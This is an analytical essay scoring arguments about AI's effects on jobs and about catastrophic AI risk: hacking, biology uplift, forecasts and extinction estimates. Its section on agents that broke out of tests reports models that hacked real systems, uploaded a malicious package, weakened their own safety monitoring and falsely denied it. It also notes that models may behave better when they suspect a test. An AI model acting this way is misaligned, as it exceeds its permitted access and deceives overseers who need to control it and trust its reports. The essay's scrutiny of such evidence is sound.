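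Anyone who fills in a table like the one above knows how each case ended, so hindsight bias can affect the scores, which are easy to change. Taking half a mark from the 1946 report for Mind would lower it to 3 of 5, on the wrong side of the line. Giving Idso a mark for Summary would raise him to exactly two thirds. Scorers who did not know the outcomes would be better, but nearly everyone who can judge a study of asbestos knows what asbestos does. Scoring disputes that are still open, and not changing the scores before the outcome is known, would avoid the problem.

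With 15 cases, a determined author could also probably find eight questions that fitted any set of outcomes. The new cases come from only two disputes. Southwood's report scored 5 of 7 but was wrong about the human risk, which counts against using the total score. It supports giving priority to Power, but one more case is weak evidence.

The questions test an argument's form and can also miss plain errors in its inputs, which someone has to check separately. Huber and Mills disputed a definite claim, gave a date and published figures that others could check, but their figures for the electricity each machine used were several times too high.

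Authors can imitate some of the markers. Kehoe passed the Mind marker because he promised to stop sales, although the promise carried little risk for him. A company can easily pay a writer to add a list of assumptions. Imitation need not be dishonest, since on Kunda's account people who want a particular answer sincerely try to meet a neutral reader's standards.

Other markers are harder to fake. A company that pays for a study large and long enough to find the harm, and lets outsiders run it and keep the data, may get an answer it does not want. Power, Baseline and Data therefore deserve more trust than Stated and Mind. They are also harder to apply, because a reader has to know how long a disease takes to appear, or who else has the measurements, and people who give bad reassurances seldom volunteer that information.

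## AI and jobs: does the 1960s answer still hold?

In 1966 the automation commission said that machines would not cause mass unemployment over the next ten years if demand kept pace, and it was right. People now cite that history against the fear that AI will put millions out of work. Studies can show what AI has done to employment so far, but its long-term effect depends on whether people will keep getting the new work that technology creates, and researchers can't measure that yet.

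### Payrolls and layoffs in late 2026

American unemployment is low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put it at 4.1% in October, and HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) gives 4.0% for November, the same rate as when the commission reported. But hiring is weak. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, and that the Bureau cut its September and October payroll estimates by a combined 78,000.

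An effect of AI would have to be very large to show up in monthly payroll figures. The margin of error on one month's change is more than 100,000 jobs either way, and Goldman Sachs economists estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in the industries it affects by about 11,000 jobs a month.

Goldman also counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026 that companies blamed on AI, about 0.13% of the country's roughly 160 million payroll jobs. The count leaves out companies that stopped hiring or let teams shrink as people left. It may also include cuts that AI did not make possible, since some companies shed staff to pay for AI. The monthly numbers vary widely. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October.

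Goldman also estimates that construction jobs linked to data centres are 319,000 above trend. This is an estimated departure from a trend, while the earlier figure is a tally of announcements, so the difference of 111,000 is not a net gain in jobs. The construction jobs also end when the buildings are finished.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best evidence that people may already be losing jobs to AI comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees of firms that use the payroll company ADP. They divided occupations into fifths by exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could speed up or take over.

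Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 workers rather than 110 for every 100 in 2022), up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

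This shortfall is serious for new workers but small for the whole economy. People aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. If AI caused the whole gap and nobody shut out of an exposed job found another one, a loss of 21 jobs per 100 among these exposed young workers comes to at most 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21, or 1.2% of all jobs in the sample. Total employment in the sample grew by 6% over the same period.

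It is less certain that AI caused the gap. The researchers compared the most and least exposed fifths, adjusting for other differences between occupations. A study can usually detect an effect only if it is at least about 2.8 times the standard error, and the last column of this table shows that threshold.

| Allowing for | Gap for ages 22 to 25, in points | Plausible range | Smallest gap it would usually detect |
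|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 | 10 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 | 11 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 | −19 to +1 | 15 |
| Interest rates, degrees and remote work | −8 | −19 to +3 | 16 |

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI halves, and chance could explain the rest. But they point out that AI may replace the knowledge people learn at college, so adjusting for degrees could remove part of the effect they want to measure. They also report that exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging in some periods before ChatGPT, and that the gap is wider in ADP's records than in national surveys. In favor of an AI effect, the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated where people use AI to do a task for them rather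 than to help them do it.

The jobs also disappeared in an unusual way. Companies hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI but did not lose or dismiss more of them. Goldman found the opposite pattern in 25 occupations that past technologies had hit hard, according to Zhao Ying's report in Chinese for the financial site Wallstreetcn. The rate at which workers left rose in 19 of the 25, by 3.8 points on average, while the hiring rate fell in 13, by 0.7 points. Either something other than technology is holding back the hiring of young people, or AI affects jobs differently from earlier machines.

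### New graduates

*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) compares only people with degrees, which weakens the objection about education. It measures each major's exposure to AI by the jobs its graduates usually took before ChatGPT, so later use of AI could not have changed the measure. According to the Census Bureau's summary, initial employment among the most exposed new graduates fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. The design can't easily separate the effects of AI from other things that hurt the same majors, such as the end of a hiring boom in technology.

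Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, worried that the graduates of 2026 might face the highest unemployment in years. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked this against the government's household survey for June, July and August. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also counted people who wanted a job but were not classed as unemployed, since the Ad Hoc Committee had complained about this kind of omission in 1964. Including them raised the rate by nearly two points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

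Surveys of this kind reach few new graduates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reaches 2,000 each summer and 6% of them are unemployed. Comparing two summers would reliably detect only a rise of about two points or more. Fink's spike did not happen, but a smaller rise could have gone unnoticed. These surveys also count a graduate who takes a job in a café as employed, so unemployment could stay flat while graduates' earnings fell as Orr and colleagues found.

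### Employers who adopted AI

If AI is destroying jobs, employers who use it should need fewer people than similar employers who don't. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, tested this in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, customer support and teaching, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours.

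By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, the earnings and hours of people who used chatbots had changed by about the same amount as those of people who didn't, and the data rule out an average effect of more than 2%. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had also changed by about the same amount as at other workplaces, again to within 2%.

Denmark also had fewer young people in several exposed occupations, but the employers who adopted chatbots were not the main cause of the fall. Young workers' share of jobs, about 8%, had dropped by about 0.6 percentage points. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that chatbots could explain at most 0.14 points of that drop, or about a quarter.

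This is the most direct causal test so far, but it would miss a harm that affected all employers alike. If managers everywhere stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon, the comparison would show no difference between adopters and non-adopters. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge the problem and argue that such effects are small.

Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found the mix of occupations across the whole American workforce broadly stable in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release, up to about August 2025. That is good evidence against an upheaval. But the whole shortfall among young workers comes to about 1% of jobs, which would be hard to see in a measure of everyone's occupation. The measure would also miss losses spread evenly across occupations.

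### Why a small effect so far is not a forecast

These studies put an upper limit on the harm AI had done by a certain date, but not on the harm it may do later. Similarly, the good health of recently hired asbestos workers did not show that asbestos was safe. The Danish records stop at the end of 2024, and AI has changed quickly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI's score on a software engineering benchmark rose from 4.4% to 71.7% between 2023 and 2024. Only a quarter of American workplaces used AI by late 2026, according to Census Bureau figures that Lichtenberg cites.

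In *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026), Lichtenberg reports that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, a study made while the economy is growing can show little about how many jobs AI could replace. Lichtenberg adds in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman expects the present market, in which companies do little hiring or firing, to last another year.

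Forecasts vary widely. Goldman assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15% and estimates that up to 9% of workers could lose their current jobs along the way. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. He multiplied the share of work he expected AI to take over profitably (under 5%) by the savings measured in early experiments. Both are scenario projections, and Acemoglu's would rise in proportion if AI took over more of the work.

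### Will new work stay human?

The commission's answer was an argument with four premises:

1. Machines raise output per hour.
2. People or governments spend the extra income, so total output rises as well.
3. The extra output creates tasks that people do better or more cheaply than machines.
4. Displaced workers can move into those tasks.

Charles Killingsworth and the commission disagreed mainly about whether workers could move to other work, while the present dispute is mainly about whether people will still be better than machines at the new tasks.

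Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have developed the best-known theory in favour of the 1960s answer. In their theory, automation takes tasks away from people, and new tasks in which people have an advantage give work back. David Autor and colleagues estimated in *New Frontiers* (2024) that most Americans now work in job specialties that did not exist in 1940. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same process starting with AI. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI's output and fitting AI into office routines. Chatbot users who changed occupation also tended to move into better-paid work.

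Brynjolfsson and colleagues say people stayed employed through earlier waves of technology because of "the generality of human capability". A person displaced by one machine could learn to do something no machine could do. Economists who think AI breaks the pattern reply that this protects workers only while people are more versatile than machines. Daniel Susskind, in *A World Without Work* (2020), calls the belief that people will be best at whatever new tasks arise the "superiority assumption". For example, a better AI system might well take over checking the output of other AI systems, one of the new jobs in the Danish survey.

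Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model the disagreement in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by complexity and let machines take over increasingly complex ones. If human work includes enough tasks of unlimited complexity, people always have something valuable to do and wages can rise forever. If the complexity of tasks has a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation outpaces investment.

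One argument that people will still have work holds even if AI becomes better at everything. Suppose an hour of computing can earn $500 designing drugs, or do bookkeeping that would take a person ten hours at $20 an hour. A company would use the computing for drugs and hire a bookkeeper, because using it for bookkeeping would save only $200. But the bookkeeper can't charge more than the computing that would replace her. If companies build so many computers that an hour of computing costs $1, nobody will pay a person more than 10 cents an hour for bookkeeping. That wouldn't cover her food, just as ploughing no longer covered the cost of a horse's feed after farmers bought tractors.

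This defence therefore shows that there would be work, but not that the work would pay a living wage. The evidence so far favours the economists who expect people to do the new work. But it comes from AI that could not yet do most jobs from start to finish, so it hardly tests Susskind's objection.

### One reassurance and one alarm

People often say that technology always creates more jobs than it destroys. On the other side, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Six of the eight markers apply to these two claims:

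| Marker | "Technology always creates more jobs" | Amodei's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Fails. The number of jobs stands in for pay and for who loses. | Passes. It gives a size, a date and a cause. |
| Looked | Half. The past record is real, but says nothing about current hiring. | Half. Others have since found a gap among the young but no general loss. |
| Stated | Fails. "Always" has no period and no conditions. | Half. It has a period but no stated assumptions. |
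| Power | Fails. Past machines could not do most human work. | Fails. There is no calculation that could have given a lower answer. |
| Data | Passes. Employment records are public. | Fails. Outsiders can't examine a personal judgment. |
| Mind | Fails. Its defenders can call any loss temporary. | Half. Unemployment below 10% until May 2030 would refute it. |

The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, offers a more careful reassurance. In *AI and the Labor Market*, it says that any effect of AI on net employment so far is "likely positive" and recommends that the government track the effect better. That claim is about the present, so people can check it. The payroll data suggest there has been no large loss of jobs, but they don't show a gain.

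Past experience makes Amodei's forecast look very unlikely. Goldman estimates that each 1% that technology adds to productivity raises unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 points, and that the effect fades after about two years. Raising unemployment from 4% to 10% would therefore take a productivity gain of 15% to 20% within roughly two years, at least as much as Goldman expects from the whole transition to AI. Reaching 20% would take a gain of 40% or more. But the effect fades because displaced people find new work. If Susskind is right, unemployment would build up instead, and a slower productivity gain could raise it just as far.

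So far, employment of young people in exposed jobs has fallen by 11% in three and a half years, far less than the half in Amodei's forecast. Amodei sells AI, and a frightening forecast might advertise its power, but he also has reason to play down the harm, so his motives don't help in judging the number.

### What to watch

Several observations over the next few years would favour one side or the other:

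| Observation | If new work stays human | If AI breaks the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Gap among young workers | It narrows as they move into new jobs | It spreads to people in their thirties and forties |
| Employers who adopt AI | They employ as many people as similar employers who don't | They shrink their staff, or produce much more without hiring |
| The next recession | Exposed occupations recover with the economy | Companies don't refill the jobs they cut |
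| New tasks, such as checking AI's work | People still do them years later | AI takes them over soon after they appear |
| Pay | It rises along with output per hour | It stalls or falls while output per hour speeds up |

Goldman expects companies to cut jobs during the recession, so that period would be especially informative. But employment falls in every recession, so a fall alone would prove little, and the recovery matters more.

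Two trackers already publish some of this evidence. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a dashboard that reports ADP employment by age and AI exposure every month. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims. Its initial findings showed no statewide rise in claims from highly exposed occupations, according to *California launches tool to track whether AI is costing workers jobs* (Padilla, 2026). But people who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so this tracker would miss most of the graduates whom companies never hired.

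## AI and large-scale harm: applying the markers

Researchers can use payroll records to check month by month what AI has done to jobs, but people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe have no comparable data. Some expect criminals or governments to misuse AI to attack computer networks or make biological weapons. Others expect AI systems to act against the people who run them. The most extreme fear is human extinction. In May 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement, quoted by Brookings, that called for treating that risk as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war but didn't specify its cause, size or date.

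Evidence about one of these fears doesn't settle another. A program that helps a hacker need not have aims of its own, and a program that disobeys its operators may be far too weak to threaten humanity. But an AI could hardly wipe people out on its own unless it could do great damage and would defy its operators, so proof that AI can't do these things would refute that fear. Proof that it can would only remove one reason to doubt it.

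### Hacking and Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it called a leap in finding software weaknesses and working out how to exploit them. It gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could repair their own software. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders couldn't test the model.

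The research organisation Epoch AI checked each skill separately in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits weaknesses. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen no difference between the two models. Epoch AI's explanation was that some comparisons had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos, and others had used tests so easy that both models scored close to the maximum.

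The evidence on finding weaknesses is less clear. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so people were also searching much harder. That extra effort could explain the increase even if AI had not become better at finding flaws. Epoch AI found no good benchmark for this skill that could separate the two explanations.

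One useful counter-example is curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, whose programmers had already searched its code with other AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it outdid the earlier tools. Curl was about the hardest test available, since others had already found the easy flaws, but the result suggests that earlier models were good at the job too.

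Epoch AI thought that releasing such models widely would force companies to repair flaws much faster, and it did not conclude that the warning was hype. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute also found a marked improvement on simulated multi-stage attacks, although Quinn reports that the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin re-examined his own alarmed video about the model and put himself at "50/50".

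Attackers are already using AI, so this dispute is about the size of the harm. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2025 International AI Safety Report treated AI hacking as largely hypothetical, but the 2026 edition described real incidents, including partly autonomous attacks by state-level hackers.

### Trials of help with biology

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI, reports that by early 2025 one OpenAI model had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Nobody knew whether a beginner could turn such answers into laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. The participants spent eight weeks attempting tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only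 the internet, and the other half could also use the best AI models of the time without some of their usual safeguards.

Experts had expected AI to help a great deal. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict how many participants would complete the three core tasks. Thirty of them were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the forecasts with the results:

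| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This result doesn't prove that AI is no help, because only nine people in the whole trial succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that this gave them a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Their pooled estimate for all the tasks is more informative. It suggests that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 gave novices a very large benefit, but it can't rule out a doubling.

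AI helped much more with work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, and beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. One explanation for the gap between the two studies is that beginners lack skills that only practice can teach.

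That explanation now looks incomplete. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the transcripts and notebooks from one of the laboratory tasks. In the original analysis, 56 AI users had asked for the right materials but only 12 of them finished, which suggested that the rest lacked manual skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, so as many as 41% of the people with a workable plan had succeeded, compared with 21% on the original count. The AI models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on people's inexperience as a defence.

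Newer trials have given reassuring results, but they have their own limits. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a trial in which 527 teams played the part of attackers. Overall, AI's help fell below the researchers' threshold for concern, and biology worried them least. In November the developer Reflection tested whether its Beam model gave novices more help than Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam the lower score, though the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison helps show whether releasing Beam adds to the danger, but it can't show how much AI helps because both groups had an AI. Kehoe's baseline had a similar flaw, because his Mexican villagers ate from leaded dishes.

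None of this covers people who already have some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests they may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers.

### Agents that broke out of tests

People who fear that AI systems will act against their operators should expect early signs, such as programs that exceed their instructions. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four such cases. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. Staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's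 *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report similar incidents involving Meta and Google models.

These cases show that AI agents don't always stay where their makers put them, but not that the agents wanted to harm anyone. Anthropic judged that its models had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, and it found no attempt at concealment. The difference between recklessness and rebellion may not matter to the owners of those systems.

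OpenAI has described behaviour that is harder to excuse. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), in two cases agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought harmless over-persistence might explain this but had no satisfying explanation.

Most of this evidence comes from the companies, which hold the logs and choose when to publish. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian health-insurance data portal in June, and the government heard of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The number of published incidents is therefore a minimum. Outsiders also can't tell from it whether agents are getting worse, because they don't know how many tests the companies ran.

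### When powerful AI will arrive

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI overtakes human programmers early in 2027 and soon automates the economy. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone. Its supplements set out the calculations behind the dates, so critics could check them.

One calculation used METR's measurements of the longest task that AI can complete, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. The forecasters gave about 40% of the weight to a curve in which this length first doubled in 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time. A computational physicist who read the code worked out that the endless series of doublings (4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.65 and so on) takes only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months in total. The curve therefore reaches tasks of infinite length by January 2029,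 whether AI could manage 15 minutes of work in April 2025 or a billionth of a second. Since the curve gives the same end date from any starting length, the measurements can't have had much influence on that date.

The physicist also fitted two simple curves to the eleven measurements. Both fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one reached infinity and the other reached only tasks lasting a few months. He offered no forecast of his own, and a bad calculation doesn't prove that its conclusion is false. The forecasters admitted several mistakes and changed the model, but they still thought 2027 was a serious possibility.

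The forecasters have also checked their predictions against results. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on a software engineering test in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a forecast of 85%, but OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted. Later in 2026, the forecasters raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. They graded their own work, but they published every prediction and result. FutureSearch, which contributed to the original forecast, reports that the lead forecasters' expected dates moved back to 2029 and about 2032 during 2025. The forecasters revised those dates again in April 2026, after finding that task lengths were doubling every four months.

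Other forecasters expect a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before companies released their later 2026 models.

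The best-known careful case that AI will bring slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and stress that they don't mean to understate its effects. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, they distinguish inventing a method, turning it into a useful product, and getting society to adopt it. For example, a better language model is an invention, a research tool for lawyers is a product, and law firms may take years to rely on the tool.

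Slow adoption is good evidence about AI's effects on jobs and economic growth, because employers do adopt technology slowly. It is much weaker evidence about hacking or agents that escape, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for employers to change their habits. Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, before anyone had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" treats catastrophic risks separately and recommends stronger defences, so it doesn't rest its whole case on slow adoption, though people who quote only the word "normal" often do.

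*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* objects to readers who adopted the normal-technology view because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them. It argues that one product release should not change anyone's mind about the course of AI. The same applies to people frightened by a single impressive release. But the guide also remarks that each of two opposed worldviews can seem self-evident to its believers, and someone who holds a view that way needs to say what accumulation of evidence would count against it.

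### Estimates of extinction

People who fear extinction often estimate its probability. Vanderbilt University (2023) lists estimates for this century of one in six and nearly one in five for existential catastrophe from all causes, and one in two for the collapse of civilisation. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such numbers express personal judgment. An insurer can count past car crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the odds of an asteroid strike from physics, but nobody has a record of extinctions by AI or a tested theory of how one would happen. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that firm evidence might come too late, but reply that governments must still set priorities, and that they don't spend much on preparing for alien invasion.

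The philosopher David Thorstad takes the high numbers for granted and asks what follows. Harris summarises his paper "High Risk, Low Reward", which disputes the claim that slightly reducing the risk of extinction is worth more than almost anything else because the future could be so long. In its simplest form the argument runs as follows. Suppose that humanity faces the same risk r in every century, and that each century it survives has value v. If people get through this century, they can expect v/r in total, which is six centuries' worth when r is one in six. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f lowers it by f × r, so the gain is

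f × r × v/r = f × v.

If every century carries the same risk, eliminating all of this century's risk adds the value of one century, whether that risk is one in six or one in a thousand. A pessimist who expects high risk in every century can't appeal to a vast future, because humanity would probably not survive to see it.

The weak point is the assumption that the risk stays the same. If it fell to one in 10,000 per century after this one, surviving this century would be worth 10,000 centuries, and cutting a one-in-six risk by a tenth would be worth about 167 centuries. Many people who fear AI expect the danger to pass once someone has learned to build it safely. Thorstad also doesn't argue here that the risk is small. He deflates one reason for giving it priority, but a simpler reason remains, since a 1% chance of killing everyone alive means 80 million expected deaths.

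Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most alarming case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It has four main steps:

1. Companies train AI without being able to specify or read what it ends up wanting.
2. A powerful AI will therefore want things its makers did not intend.
3. An AI much cleverer than people would get what it wants, and would use up what people need to live.
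4. Methods that control weaker AI may fail on a stronger one, and the first failure would be final.

The book gives a mechanism and a remedy, an international ban. It gives no date, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend by arguing that one can foresee an outcome without knowing when it will happen, as with an ice cube melting in hot water. This is reasonable, but their confidence is harder to justify. Their argument has four steps, and if each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 41% chance. Even at 95% each, it would have only an 81% chance. The conclusion is nearly certain only if all four steps are, and the evidence for the third and fourth is mostly analogy.

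The fourth step also lets Yudkowsky and Soares answer years of good behaviour by saying that the AI was not yet strong enough to matter. By the same reasoning, bad behaviour by today's agents is only weak evidence for their view. Their argument is still open to one challenge, because their prediction concerns AI built with roughly present methods and understanding. If researchers could reliably predict an AI's goals from its training, that would undermine the first step.

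### "Hoax" and past panics

On 14 September 2026 President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (2026). This accuses people of inventing the fear without addressing AI itself. The accusation is also false for many who hold the fear, including Yudkowsky, who has warned of the danger for some twenty years, starting long before there was much money in it.

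By October the president had announced a government task force on advanced AI, and in November his tone changed further. Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026) quotes him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026), he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed to be managed carefully but that the United States opposed robust regulation. These later remarks are compatible with a sensible policy. But Trump did not say what had changed, so nobody can tell whether evidence or politics prompted the shift, or what would prompt another.

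Simply pointing to past panics has a little more substance, since past alarms are evidence. But it still fails here, because more than half of the warnings in Mazur's sample proved valid, and human extinction could never appear in the record.

### Scores before the outcome

Nobody knows how the AI disputes will end, so hindsight can't influence these scores as it could have influenced those for asbestos and lead. The scores use the same marks as the earlier table.

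| Position | Claim | Looked | Stated | Power | Baseline | Data | Summary | Mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI on Mythos | Y | Y | Y | ½ | ½ | Y | Y | ½ |
| Laboratory trial of 2025 | Y | Y | Y | ½ | Y | Y | Y | ½ |
| *AI as Normal Technology*, on catastrophe | Y | ½ | ½ | N | – | Y | – | – |
| "Hoax" | N | N | N | N | – | N | – | N |
| *AI 2027* | Y | Y | Y | N | – | Y | N | Y |
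| Yudkowsky and Soares | Y | ½ | ½ | N | – | – | – | ½ |

*AI 2027* fails the Summary marker because the graph most readers saw did not come from the model, as its authors have admitted. It fails the Power marker because of the disputed curve. The scores rate the arguments, so a paper can score poorly and still reach a true conclusion.

The two careful studies pass Power only in part, because each could detect some effects but miss others. They also answer narrower questions than the rest. No one has yet produced either a reassurance or an alarm about extinction that would pass Power.

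### Who gains

An AI company can profit from a frightening warning, because technology that seems dangerous also seems powerful. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina discusses a researcher who put the chance of extinction by 2030 above 10%. She asks whether such talk is a ploy to raise the share price before a stock-market launch, and guesses that the truth lies "somewhere in the middle". Anthropic did sell shares to the public that November. But companies also profit from seeming safe, since frightened governments may restrict them. Readers can't learn anything from warnings or reassurances if they assume that all warnings are advertising and all reassurances are lobbying.

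Critics and campaigners have interests too. Yudkowsky and Soares work for an institute that campaigns against building such AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor are writing a book about their view. Rodriguez and Jia work with SecureBio, which exists to prevent biological disasters. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be right, but the essay's popularity has no bearing on whether companies adopt technology slowly.

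The laboratory trial handled its funders' interests well. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, and Sentinel Bio, which pays for work on preventing pandemics, so they might have hoped for opposite results. Each had one adviser on the project, and neither controlled the design. The researchers registered their main question in advance and judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

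### What a clean record shows

Suppose a company runs an agent through 1,000 tests and it never breaks a rule. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be three in 1,000. If customers run the agent a million times a day, it could break rules 3,000 times a day. The tests would be good evidence that the agent usually follows the rules, but they wouldn't justify giving it control of a power station.

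Even that limit assumes that the tests resemble real use. Models that suspect a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, which makes good results harder to interpret. The next model may also have abilities its predecessor lacked, so its makers have to start counting again. A long clean record for weaker models is poor evidence of safety, like the good health of newly hired asbestos workers, and with AI the hazard also grows every few months.

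The absence of a catastrophe so far is even weaker evidence. About four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI has not killed millions of people. If the yearly chance of such a catastrophe had been a constant p, the chance of four years without one would be (1 − p)<sup>4</sup>, which falls to 5% only when p is about 53%. Four years without a catastrophe therefore rule out hardly any estimate that people seriously propose.

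### Harms that nobody could count afterwards

The fear that AI could cause extinction differs from the earlier cases in two ways. Doctors could eventually count sick asbestos workers by their years of exposure, but we have only one planet, so nobody can compare outcomes with and without powerful AI. Governments could take lead out of petrol after learning of the harm, although too late for many children, whereas nobody would be left to correct a mistake that caused extinction. Both differences make it unreasonable to demand proof of harm before taking precautions, as Kehoe did.

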